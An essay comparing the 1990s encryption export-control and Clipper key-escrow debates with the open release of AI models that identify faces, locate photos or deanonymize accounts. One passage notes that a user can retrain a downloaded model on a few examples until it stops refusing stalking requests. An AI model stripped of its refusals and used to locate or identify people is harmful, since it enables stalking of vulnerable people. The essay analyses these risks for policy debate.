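# The 1990s encryption debates and the open release of AI models that can identify people

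## Encryption, open-weight models and the comparison between them

In the 1990s the United States government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By January 2000 it had abandoned most of that effort. Advocates of openly released AI models now cite that outcome as a precedent. Does it show that limits on such models would also fail, or that they would be wrong?

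A limit on a technology fails if the people it targets get the technology anyway. It is wrong if it does the public more harm than good or takes away something they have a right to, and it can do either even if it works. Evidence that strong encryption spread abroad despite the controls therefore helps to show that the controls failed, but showing that they were also wrong takes a further argument.

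Not everyone accepts that encryption is the right precedent. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asks whether restricting open models is like restricting nuclear weapons exports or like the old bans on public-key cryptography, which now underlies online banking and commerce. The brief leaves the question open. The comparison with encryption is most awkward for models that can identify or locate people, because encryption's defenders argued for privacy and these models can take it away.

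### Encryption and key length

An encryption program uses a key, which is a string of bits (ones and zeros), to turn a readable message into text that looks like noise. Someone with the right key can reverse the process. Grimmett (2001), in *Encryption Export Controls*, a report for Congress, gave the usual key length as 40 to 128 bits.

Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver had to hold the same key, which they had to exchange beforehand by a secure route, such as a courier. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, explained why this method could not serve a large network. Among n users there are (n² − n)/2 possible pairs, and each pair needs its own key, so a thousand users need 499,500 keys and a million need about 500 billion. People who have never met also often want to do business immediately, and will not wait for a courier to deliver a key.

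Diffie and Hellman's remedy, public-key cryptography, gives each user two related keys, one for scrambling and one for unscrambling. The user publishes the scrambling key in a directory and keeps the other secret. A stranger looks up the published key, scrambles a message with it and sends the result over an open line. An eavesdropper who has both the published key and the scrambled message still can't read it, because working out the secret key from the published one would take far too much computing (their example was 10^100 instructions). A million users now need only a million pairs of keys.

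Diffie and Hellman did not have a finished system of this kind. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, credit Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT with putting the idea into practice in 1977. Their method, RSA, is named after their initials. With public keys, nobody outside the conversation has to hold or carry anything secret, so the police have no third party to approach. Officials later tried to restore one through key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of users' keys and releases them to the authorities on a lawful order.

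Most products use a public key only to send a short shared key, then encrypt the message with that shared key. The key lengths that people argued over in the 1990s (40, 56 and 128 bits) are lengths of shared keys.

Key length matters because an attacker with no better method can try every key. Each bit is either one or zero, so a key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and each added bit doubles that number. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, or about 72 quadrillion, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38. As an illustration, an attacker might be able to afford one machine that tests a billion keys a second, or a thousand such machines.

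| Key length | Possible keys | One machine tries them all in | A thousand machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years | 10^19 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possibilities, which helps very little in the last row. A 56-bit key will stop a nosy neighbor but not a government, which has the budget to try every key. No budget is large enough to find a 128-bit key by trial and error, and the sender hardly notices the longer key.

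### Export controls

Export controls require a government license to send listed goods, software or technical data abroad or provide them to foreigners. The United States keeps two main lists. The State Department runs the Munitions List, which covers weapons; *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (1999) mentions guns, tanks and warplanes. The Commerce Department runs the Commerce Control List, which covers many dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The Munitions List is much worse for exporters. Grimmett explains that a company could not challenge in court the decision to put its product on that list, and that the law did not require officials to consider whether foreigners could already buy the same thing from someone else.

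Officials added encryption to the Munitions List in 1954 because hardly anyone but soldiers, diplomats and spies used it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licenses. By the 1990s banks and software companies wanted encryption too, which made it dual-use in the ordinary sense of having both civilian and military uses, but officials still licensed it as a weapon. The term has since widened. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) called AI dual-use because people can use it for civilian and military ends and, more broadly, for beneficial and harmful ones. The broader sense fits identification better, because a stalker is more likely than an army to misuse a face-matching model.

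Under the Commerce Department's rules, "export" also included releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States, according to Denning and Baugh (1999) in *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*. Posting a program on the internet counted as well. Americans could still use any encryption at home and send encrypted messages abroad, because the rules applied to encryption tools, not to the messages. In 1994 the limit for most software was 40 bits, and the State Department rejected most applications to export anything stronger. Companies therefore often sold foreign customers "export-grade" encryption, a deliberately weakened version that typically used 40-bit keys.

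Kehl and colleagues give the main dates of the encryption debates. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let individuals encrypt their own email and files. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones, and the government would hold a copy of every key. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption, whatever the key length, and the Commerce Department issued the rules to do so in January 2000.

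### Open weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that developers adjust during training and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download, run and modify the weights, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service.

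The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, sets out a scale of openness for AI models. It runs from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and paid access through a programming interface, to downloadable weights such as those of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The most open models are those whose developers also publish the training data and code. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish the data and code, so the common term "open source" is usually wrong for their models.

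A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used after release. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a user's access and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Suppose the staff of a closed service notice that a man is uploading hundreds of photographs of the same woman and asking where each one was taken. They can close his account. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no staff are monitoring his requests. If the model refuses them, he can retrain it on a few examples until it stops refusing, or download a copy that someone else has already altered.

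The same lack of oversight benefits a hospital that wants help with its patients' notes without sending them to a third party.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes open release as one-directional. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people download models, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards that as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But someone determined can still find a copy that another user saved or posted elsewhere. Open models closely resemble encryption software in this respect, because Meta cannot recall Llama, just as Zimmermann could not recall PGP once it had been distributed.

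### Three ways to identify a person

An identification capability is the ability to work out who someone is, or where they are, from a face, a photograph, a voice or a piece of writing.

Face matching is the most familiar kind of identification. For example, a man wearing smart glasses could look at a fellow passenger on a train and see her name on his phone. In June 2026, Horne relayed a report that Meta had added code for such a feature to its glasses' companion app but had not switched it on (*Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, 2026). Meta said it was only exploring the technology, and it removed the code the day after the news broke, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026).

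Meanwhile, a security researcher had reverse-engineered the app. In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, Buchodi (2026) fed it a test photograph. The software found the face, converted it into a list of 2,048 numbers, and searched for a similar list among those stored on the phone. If it found a match, it displayed "Person Recognized". It measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in a space of 2,048 dimensions. This cosine is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. Two pictures of the same person should give arrows that point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine close to 1. Whoever runs such a system has to choose how high the cosine must be to count as a match.

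If someone posts the view from the kitchen window of a new apartment, a model may be able to estimate where it is, even without an address or caption. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) instructs a model to weigh evidence such as landmarks, lettering, architecture, road signs, vegetation and terrain. The language on a sign may narrow the search to a country and the trees may narrow it to a region, after which a bus stop may be enough to identify the place. *VeilLens* (2026) grades such guesses by their distance from the true location, from half a kilometer (the right block) to 100 kilometers (the right region), and counts anything within 10 kilometers as a failure of privacy. A guess that is 10 kilometers off won't lead anyone to a front door, but it may reveal the new city of a woman who has moved to get away from a former partner.

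The third capability is deanonymization, the linking of an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real person. For example, a nurse might complain about her hospital under a made-up name and, over three years, also mention where she trained, her dog's breed and a half-marathon. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built a system that links such accounts to people using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It extracts identifying details from the account's posts and searches a pool of candidates for people with similar details. A model then reasons about the closest few and gives a confidence level for its best guess. If that level is below a chosen threshold, the system gives no name.

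Two measures describe the effect of that cutoff. Suppose an investigator wants names for 100 accounts, and the system offers 50 names, of which 45 are right. Its precision, the share of named matches that are right, is 90%. Its recall, the share of all targets correctly named, is 45%. A stricter cutoff usually raises precision and lowers recall. The pool of candidates also affects accuracy. A blind guess between two candidates is right half the time, but picking the right person out of 10,000 takes much better evidence. If the nurse is not in the pool, any name the system offers is wrong.

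### Model, data and operator

Each of these capabilities needs a model, data to compare against, and someone to run the search. The one that is hard to obtain varies a good deal between capabilities.

The model is the easy part of identifying people by their faces. The three models Buchodi found totaled about 100 megabytes, small enough to arrive on a phone with an app. Buchodi did not see Meta send any identity data to the test account. Without a reference database of labeled faces, the software can measure a stranger's face but cannot match it to a name. Somebody who copied the models off the phone would not have Meta's enormous collection of pictures and names. That person could build a small database from a school yearbook or a company's staff page, but could then name only people from that school or company.

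Much of the data needed to locate a photograph is already in the model. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes older systems as dividing the globe into grid cells and picking the most likely cell for each picture. Newer models learned in training what streets, signs and plants look like in many places, and an operator can give them web search for the rest. According to *GEO-Detective*, ordinary users now reach an accuracy that once required expertise.

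The information needed to identify the person behind an anonymous account is often already public, in old posts and professional profiles, but the labor to search through it was scarce. Lermen and colleagues stress that their models use the same clues a good investigator would, but faster and at lower cost. An automated search takes minutes and costs $1 to $4 per profile, while a person might need hours. Someone must still want to identify the account holder, but no longer needs a motive strong enough to justify hours of work.

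The marginal effect of an open release, meaning what it lets people do beyond what existing tools allow, therefore depends on what they were missing. Publishing the weights may change a lot for people who lacked a model, or the skill and time that a model replaces, but it changes little for people who lacked a million labeled faces until they find some. With encryption software, by contrast, two people who each had a computer and a copy of PGP could make their own keys and start exchanging encrypted messages without data about anyone else.

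## The government's case for limiting encryption

Officials worried about encryption mainly because it threatened wiretaps. A judge could order a telephone company to let the police listen to a suspect's calls, and the police could nearly always understand what they heard. If the suspect encrypted the calls well enough, the police would hear only noise. The FBI later called this loss of access "going dark".

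In a classified 1992 report, the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities, unfettered by legal process". Jarvis and Martin quote the report at length in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. The bureau accepted that honest users needed protection their adversaries could not defeat, but it also wanted the police to be able to decrypt any conversation in real time, and proposed banning encryption that did not allow this. Louis Freeh, who became FBI director in 1993, told the House Judiciary Committee in March 1995 that no issue put public safety or national security at greater risk than encryption.

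### The value of a wiretap

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who advised the FBI, made the fullest public case for limiting encryption. Denning (1993) first explained that wiretap orders were hard to get. The police had to show probable cause that the suspect was committing a specific, serious felony and that the calls would produce evidence of it. They also had to show that other methods had failed, would not work or were too dangerous. From 1982 to 1991, state and federal agencies carried out 7,467 taps, which had led to 19,259 convictions by the time she wrote, or about 2.6 per tap. Almost two-thirds of the orders were for drug investigations. Taps had also helped stop a rocket attack on an American ally and the murder of a child, and they supplied the evidence in a Pentagon fraud case with 59 convictions.

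The count of convictions doesn't show how many cases depended on wiretaps, because some of those defendants would have gone to prison anyway. Many of the other figures came from the FBI, which was asking for new powers, including the figure of nearly $2 billion in losses prevented by its taps between 1985 and 1991. Denning herself called the benefits difficult to quantify. Still, the law allowed a tap only where ordinary methods had failed or looked hopeless, so it is reasonable to think that many of these cases depended on one.

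Denning also argued from principle. Police with a warrant can search a house, a car or a safe, and Americans accept this as part of a bargain between privacy and order. Strong encryption would give conversations an absolute protection that nothing else in a person's life has, and she doubted that anyone needed it. She thought it might even leave companies worse off, since a dishonest employee could use it to send out company secrets undetected.

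Denning's opponents answered that people had always been free to talk in a secret place or in an obscure language, and that nobody made them carry a microphone. She called these analogies invalid but gave little reason. She might have said that few gangs can do all their business in secret places, whereas a phone can encrypt every call with no effort from its owner. The two sides disagreed about whether a power to intercept a message includes a right to understand it. A warrant lets the police open a safe if they can, but it does not require the manufacturer to have kept a spare key. Denning wanted Congress to decide whether makers of encryption should have to keep one.

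### The 1994 wiretap law

Besides encryption, the FBI had to contend with changes in the phone network. New digital switches and fiber-optic lines carried hundreds of conversations in a single stream of bits, so agents could no longer tap a call by clipping a wire to the suspect's line. Freeh told Congress that new technology was already "impeding or preventing" court-authorized surveillance, according to *Wiretapping and the Digital Telephony Bill*. The *Bush Administration Memo on Digital Telephony*, which national security adviser Brent Scowcroft wrote at the end of 1991, shows that President George H. W. Bush had already approved a plan to legislate on the phone networks first and take up encryption about a year later.

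Congress passed the first part in October 1994 as the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). It requires telephone companies to design their networks so that they can pick out a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police, and it authorized $500 million to help pay for the changes. It did not cover internet services. Under the act, a telephone company need not decrypt a customer's calls unless it supplied the encryption and can undo it. If a suspect used a scrambling device bought from a shop, the police would therefore receive the calls in a form they could not understand.

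That left the government with two instruments for encryption itself, export controls and key escrow.

### Delay through export controls

Kehl and colleagues describe export controls as a way to delay the spread of strong encryption. Officials did not expect to keep it from everyone who wanted it. While the controls held, most people abroad would keep using weak products or none, and the NSA could keep reading their messages. The controls also affected the products sold in the United States. A company that wanted to sell strong encryption to Americans and weak encryption to foreigners had to make two versions of its product, and Jarvis and Martin report that many companies made only the weak one.

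Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis in a 2021 interview that the agency knew criminals, terrorists and Phil Zimmermann would "all be able to write their own crypto", but was much more worried about big companies. If someone could have guaranteed that no company making more than $10 million a year would ever write an encryption program, Baker said, the NSA "would have taken that deal". It believed that smaller developers would make mistakes it could exploit.

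Baker was recalling events from almost thirty years earlier, but two other people Jarvis and Martin interviewed support him. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's committee on encryption, also remembered commercial products as the greater threat to intelligence gathering. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold encryption and who fought the controls, said some officials were happy to let amateurs publish whatever they liked because they would "never get it right".

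If this was the aim, the controls would fail when strong encryption became part of the products ordinary people buy. PGP's spread abroad did not by itself mean they had failed.

### How the Clipper chip worked

The second instrument grew out of one such product, the TSD-3600, which AT&T announced in 1992. The device plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted the call with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key. Officials feared that criminals would buy it. The NSA designed a replacement chip, called Clipper, and AT&T agreed to use it in return for a large government order. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a briefing that FBI director William Sessions sent to the White House in February 1993, put the order at 9,000 devices for about $1,000 each. The most likely source of the $9 million was a fund of forfeited assets.

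The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip on April 16 as part of a voluntary program. Clipper would give the public encryption "more powerful than many in commercial use today", and the police would get "no new authorities" to listen in on anyone. Escrow appealed to officials because it would give the police access without weakening the encryption, which would also have let in thieves and foreign spies. Baker remembers Vice President Al Gore saying that every other option required unsatisfying compromises and that this one "elegantly addresses the issue".

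At the factory, each chip received a serial number and its own secret 80-bit key, the chip key. To allow later access, the government would split a copy of the chip key into two parts and give each to a different agency. To rebuild the key, a computer compared the two parts bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched, so 1011 and 0110 would give 1101. A thief who stole one part would learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a second part that would produce it.

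When two people made a call, their devices agreed on a session key for that call only, and a cipher called Skipjack used it to scramble the speech. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, so it had about 16.8 million times as many possible keys as DES, which used 56-bit keys. A machine that could try every DES key in 2.3 years would need about 38 million years to try every Skipjack key. The NSA kept Skipjack secret, though the White House offered to let outside experts examine it. The secrecy also protected escrow, because a programmer who knew how Skipjack worked could have written a software version without the access route.

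Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes that route. Before the conversation could start, the chip sent a string of 128 bits, the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with the chip key (80 bits)
- a checksum, a short number computed from other data so that the receiving chip could detect tampering (16 bits)

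The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper devices shared. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field, so a caller could not leave the field out.

Agents with a court order would record the call together with its access field. They would decrypt the field with the family key, read the serial number and take it to the two agencies with proof of the order. Each agency would release its part of the chip key. The agents could then combine the parts, recover the session key and listen to the call. Because the chip key never changed, only the law would prevent them from using it to decrypt any other call they had recorded from that device, including calls from before the order.

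The stored keys were the obvious weak point. The FBI's own briefing warned that anyone who obtained the list could listen without permission, and a group of leading cryptographers pressed the same concern in a 1997 report. Denning had described a design that needed no list, in which the telephone company helps to set up each session key. The caller, the recipient and the company all know two public numbers, g and a prime p, and each picks a secret exponent (a, b and c). Each raises g to their own exponent, divides the result by p and passes the remainder to the next party, with the third passing to the first. Each then raises the number they receive to their own exponent, divides by p again and passes on the remainder. Finally, each raises the second number they receive to their own exponent and takes the remainder once more. All three now hold the remainder of g^(abc) divided by p, which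 is the session key. An eavesdropper who saw only the numbers they passed could not feasibly work it out.

The company would give the police the key if they had a court order, and destroy it otherwise. The drawback was that the company had to take part in every encrypted call.

### Blaze's finding

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way to use Clipper's encryption without giving the police access. The NSA had lent him a computer card with a newer version of the chip and told him he could publish what he found. He tested how the chip made users send a valid access field.

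He tried the obvious attacks first. The chip rejected the field if he changed any one of its 128 bits, and it also rejected a genuine field from an earlier session. But the receiving chip had no copy of the sender's chip key, so it could not verify the serial number or the encrypted session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values.

A user could therefore feed made-up fields to a chip until it accepted one, which would take about 65,536 tries on average. The device at the other end would accept that field too, and the two people could talk with Skipjack's full protection. Agents who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. Blaze calls the search "a very low barrier even in 1993". The search would take nearly two hours at ten tries a second, or about eleven minutes at a hundred. The checksum also depended on the session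 key, so the user had to search again for each session. The delay would be a nuisance before a phone call, but someone sending an encrypted file could easily wait.

The flaw hurt only the police, who had been promised a way to listen to any Clipper conversation. It did not help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper's users.

Blaze sent his paper to the NSA that April and found his contacts there "extremely good natured about it". The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. Denning had assured Congress on May 3 that Clipper was a "technically sound approach" (Denning (1994), in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation*).

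### Whether criminals would use it

Many people doubted that criminals would use Clipper, since the government had announced that it could tap Clipper phones. Denning quoted the popular form of this objection: "if encryption is outlawed, only outlaws will have encryption."

She replied that most criminals would buy commercial products like everyone else rather than develop their own. Software was harder to control because strong programs were already circulating on the internet, but the police mostly tapped telephone calls. Using forbidden encryption might be troublesome enough to deter people, and Congress could make it a crime in itself, which would give the police a reason to arrest a suspect whose calls they could not understand. The Clinton administration added that terrorists would have to use the common system to deal with banks, suppliers and other outsiders.

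There is good evidence for part of Denning's reply. Everyone knew that the police could tap telephones, and the suspects in those 7,467 taps talked on them anyway. But they were using standard phones. Clipper came in an optional $1,000 device, and a criminal careful enough to spend that much on privacy would probably choose a device without escrow. Denning's reply works if escrow is built into the standard product, and a voluntary program could not guarantee that.

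Two months before the Clipper announcement, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department told the White House in a secret briefing, *Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into all encryption products", and asked for a law to require this. In April the White House was more guarded, saying that it was not proposing to prohibit encryption but also did not accept that every American had a right to "an unbreakable commercial encryption product". The public learned of the secret advice in August 1995, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, obtained the papers under the Freedom of Information Act. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* treats them as proof that the FBI wanted Clipper-type encryption to be compulsory.

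The private version of the government's case is stronger than the public one because it answers the objection about criminals. It would also require a much greater restriction, forbidding Americans to buy products that were then legal.

Denning openly wanted Congress to consider regulation. In a 1995 remark preserved by Elon University, she said it would be "folly" to let technology end electronic surveillance. She thought it "a much safer bet" to build access into the system and control its use by law. In *Encrypting the Global Information Infrastructure*, Denning (1996) also described a benefit for users. If a trusted third party kept copies of a company's keys, the company could recover its files after losing its own. This gave businesses a reason to want stored keys even if they didn't care about wiretaps, although it applies better to files than to phone calls, which nobody needs to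 decrypt after they end.

### The government side's predictions

Officials and their allies made predictions that later events could test, including several about what would happen if the government failed to act.

1. 1992, the FBI: if the government left strong encryption unregulated, criminals would gain a sanctuary that legal process could not reach.
2. February 1993, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department, in the briefing from Sessions: telephone companies and their customers would use encryption much more in the near future, and it would soon be common in every kind of communication.
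3. February 1993, the same briefing: technical means of access would work only if every encryption product included them, and that would take legislation.
4. March 1993, Denning: most criminals would use off-the-shelf encryption products and would not develop their own.
5. March 1993, Denning: other governments would probably want products that let them decrypt messages with legal authority, so American companies could take the lead in selling them.
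6. March 1993, the FBI, as Denning reported its view: if the police lost the ability to carry out electronic surveillance, thirty years of success against organized crime would be reversed.
7. April 1993, the White House: key escrow would give Americans encryption that was more secure, more convenient and less expensive than other products readily available.
8. March 1995, Freeh: unless the country resolved the encryption issue soon, the police would become unable to understand criminals' telephone conversations, and drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would use telephones with impunity.
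9. After July 1996, Freeh, as EPIC quotes him: encryption without key recovery "will devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism".

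## The case for releasing encryption freely

Opponents of the controls said that private conversation was a right, that strong encryption was already on sale abroad, that stored keys would make everyone less secure, and that American companies were losing business. Campaigners usually made these points together, but only the availability of encryption abroad affects whether the controls would fail. The other three points are reasons to think the controls were wrong, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

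### Liberty and the release of PGP

Philip Zimmermann made the liberty argument most forcefully. He was a software engineer in Colorado who also worked for the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons. In *The Early Roots of PGP*, he dates the idea for PGP to 1984, when he wanted to protect human rights abroad and grassroots political groups.

Zimmermann hurried to finish PGP because of one sentence in Senate Bill 266, a 1991 anticrime bill. It expressed the "sense of Congress" that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, Zimmermann explained that he thought this would force "trap doors" into every product. The sentence was non-binding, but he was right about where the government was heading, since the FBI proposed a ban on encryption it could not access in its classified report a year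 later.

Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments while he wrote PGP. In June 1991 he sent it to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen. Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, a network accessible to political activists worldwide. Goen posted it to Usenet, a global system of discussion groups, and marked the posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann says he believed the tag controlled where the posting went. The tag was only advisory, and PGP spread abroad quickly. Volunteers from many countries adapted it to other computers, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version in about ten languages.

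The US Customs Service opened a formal investigation in 1993, two months before the White House announced the Clipper chip. Jarvis and Martin think officials may have encouraged it to clear an obstacle to key escrow, but they don't know who started it. If prosecutors had shown that posting a program online was the same as exporting it, they could also have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States, where no law forbade it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason.

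Zimmermann had said he would share the code only with Americans. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he wrote that he had wanted it to spread worldwide, but that saying so during the investigation would have helped prove intent. He may have hoped the code would spread abroad without arranging for it to, though the choice of Peacenet makes the "US only" tag look like a weak precaution.

Phil Zimmermann argued that telephones and email had made private conversation harder. Two hundred years ago, people who wanted a private talk could go out behind the barn. He compared opening paper letters to catching fish with a hook and line, because it was slow and the authorities did it only when a case seemed to deserve it. A computer can scan everyone's email for keywords, which he compared to driftnet fishing. He gave away his encryption program, PGP, because he wanted encryption to be common. If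 most people encrypted their email, doing so would arouse no more suspicion than putting a letter in an envelope, and a government would find it hard to outlaw a program that many ordinary people used.

*Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (June 1996) concentrates on what a future government could do with a network built for wiretapping. After the 1994 wiretap law passed, the FBI asked for the capacity to tap one percent of all calls in major cities at once. American courts had been authorizing about a thousand taps a year, and Zimmermann put the increase at more than a thousandfold. He concluded that machines would have to search the calls for a word or a voice, because no force of agents could listen to so many. Congress rejected the plan, but he warned that laws can change overnight, while a network lasts for generations. If voters elected very bad people, those people could watch everyone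 who opposed them, and "it could very well be the last government we ever elect." He had given the House the same warning in 1993.

Denning relied on judges to keep wiretapping within bounds by requiring warrants. Zimmermann replied that a bad government would change the rules the judges apply. He also pointed out that, without any such change, the FBI had tapped Martin Luther King's phone and spied on the antiwar movement. The weakness in his argument is that he never estimated how likely such a government was, while police would start losing cases to encryption at once. He accepted that criminals would benefit from encryption, and compared this to the pollution and traffic that come with cars. His only support for the claim that the benefits were greater was that most people he talked to outside government thought so.

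Zimmermann proposed, as a general test for policy, asking which technologies would most help a police state and not letting the government deploy them. PGP does well on this test because it hides its users' messages from the authorities, but the test gives no reason to release software that finds people.

### Timothy May and the cypherpunks

The cypherpunks were programmers and activists who thought the way to get privacy was to write encryption software and spread it. They gathered around a mailing list that began in 1992. Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist and one of their founders, was much less reassuring than Zimmermann. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), he predicted that governments would try to stop encryption by pointing to drug dealers, tax evaders and threats to national security, and added that "many of these concerns will be valid." He expected anonymous markets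 in stolen goods, national secrets and even assassination.

May welcomed encryption anyway, because he thought it would take away much of the state's power to tax and regulate. He and the FBI expected many of the same effects but disagreed about whether they were desirable. If criminals adopted encryption, that would support May's forecast as much as the FBI's.

### Whether foreigners could get it anyway

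Zimmermann told the senators that trying to stop encryption was like trying to "legislate the tides and the weather". He had written PGP from published research and said that anyone else could have done the same.

The software industry tried to prove the point by counting products. The Software Publishers Association's *SPA Renews Call for Liberalizing Export Controls* (1993) announced in June that researchers had found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. The association called the result preliminary and had yet to investigate 63 of the foreign products. By October, foreign products no longer outnumbered American ones. Stephen Walker, a former NSA employee who ran a security company, presented the new figures to Congress on the association's behalf in *Oral Testimony* (Walker, 1993). His company kept counting until 1997, and *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*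 (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the foreign total for George Washington University.

| Date of count | Foreign products | Countries making them | American products |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 143 | 18 | 133 |
| October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 288 |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | no new count |

The 1999 survey's better-known figure, 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries, includes distributors as well as manufacturers. Americans for Computer Privacy paid part of the survey's cost. The group was a lobbying coalition of more than 100 businesses and associations, including Microsoft and Intel, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*.

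The argument holds if foreigners can buy even one good product, regardless of who had more products. Walker tested this by ordering file encryption programs that used DES, the 56-bit standard, from companies in Israel, Britain, Denmark and Germany. All of them arrived within days. To check that sellers were not keeping the good versions for Americans, he ordered one of the British programs again from a dealer in Bahrain, who said that everything he sold came straight from the manufacturer in England. At the hearing, Walker's staff scrambled a live audio link with DES software from Australia, then with software from Sweden.

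This is strong evidence that a determined buyer could get around the controls, but much weaker evidence about ordinary users. A count of products does not show how many people used each one, and only about a fifth of the 805 were known to offer anything stronger than DES. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets. Walker's test purchases therefore did not defeat the aim Baker described, which was to keep strong encryption out of mass-market products.

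Zimmermann's account also complicates the futility argument. He said that a program like PGP could have appeared anywhere, but also that he released it to "inoculate the body politic" against a ban, which assumes that his release made a difference. He recalls Robert Morris Sr., a retired NSA official, telling him in 2004 that the agency had worried especially about PGP's source code because it would teach many people how to write such software. That does not fit well with Baker's memory that the agency was unconcerned about amateurs. Both accounts are late recollections, but if Morris was right, fewer people could write such software in 1991 than the futility argument implies, and PGP helped make the argument true by teaching more people how to do it.

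### The security risks of stored keys

By 1997 the government had moved on from Clipper to "key recovery", in which approved private companies could hold the keys. That May eleven specialists, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, published a careful technical case against it, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). The paper set aside questions of rights and examined what it would take to give the police the secret access they wanted to both calls and files, worldwide, at any hour and within two hours of a request.

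Key recovery, which keeps a means of decryption available to the police, creates new ways for an encryption system to fail. In an ordinary encrypted phone call, the two devices can create a key, use it and destroy it, after which even the callers cannot decrypt a recording. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. Key recovery removes it, because someone has to keep the means of decryption for years, and a thief who breaks in next year can then decrypt this year's calls. A center that stores keys for thousands of customers is also far more attractive to thieves than any one customer, and its staff may take bribes or give in to blackmail. The customer would normally be the first to notice something wrong, but won't in this case, because the police want access without the customer's knowledge.

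Splitting each key between two agencies, as with Clipper, makes keys harder to steal. But it at least doubles the agencies' costs, and someone must still combine the parts quickly, which gives attackers another target.

The scale made all this worse. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might ask for keys. For each request, the staff of a recovery center would have to:

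- confirm that the officer is genuine
- confirm that the court order is genuine, and check the dates it covers
- identify the right target and the right data
- recover the key and deliver it securely
- keep a reliable record

The agents holding the keys would have two hours to answer a request, which would leave little time to look into anything odd. A criminal who stole an officer's digital signature key could use it to forge requests for other people's keys. Abelson and colleagues expected about 100 million internet users by 2000, and hundreds of billions of session keys. They wrote that nobody had experience running a secure system of that size.

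Another objection to key recovery was its expense. Blaze told a reporter that it takes something "we know how to do essentially for free" and makes it costly, according to Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997). Recovery centers would need trusted staff around the clock, and software makers would have to redesign their products. A center could save money by protecting every customer's session keys with a single key of its own, but anyone who stole that key could read everything. Abelson and colleagues put the total at "potentially many billions of dollars" but did not calculate it, because nobody had yet described how such a system would pay for itself.

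They also answered Denning's suggestion that businesses would want stored keys for their own use. A company needs a spare key in case it loses the original, but it can keep the spare in its own office, with a manager who knows the staff by sight.

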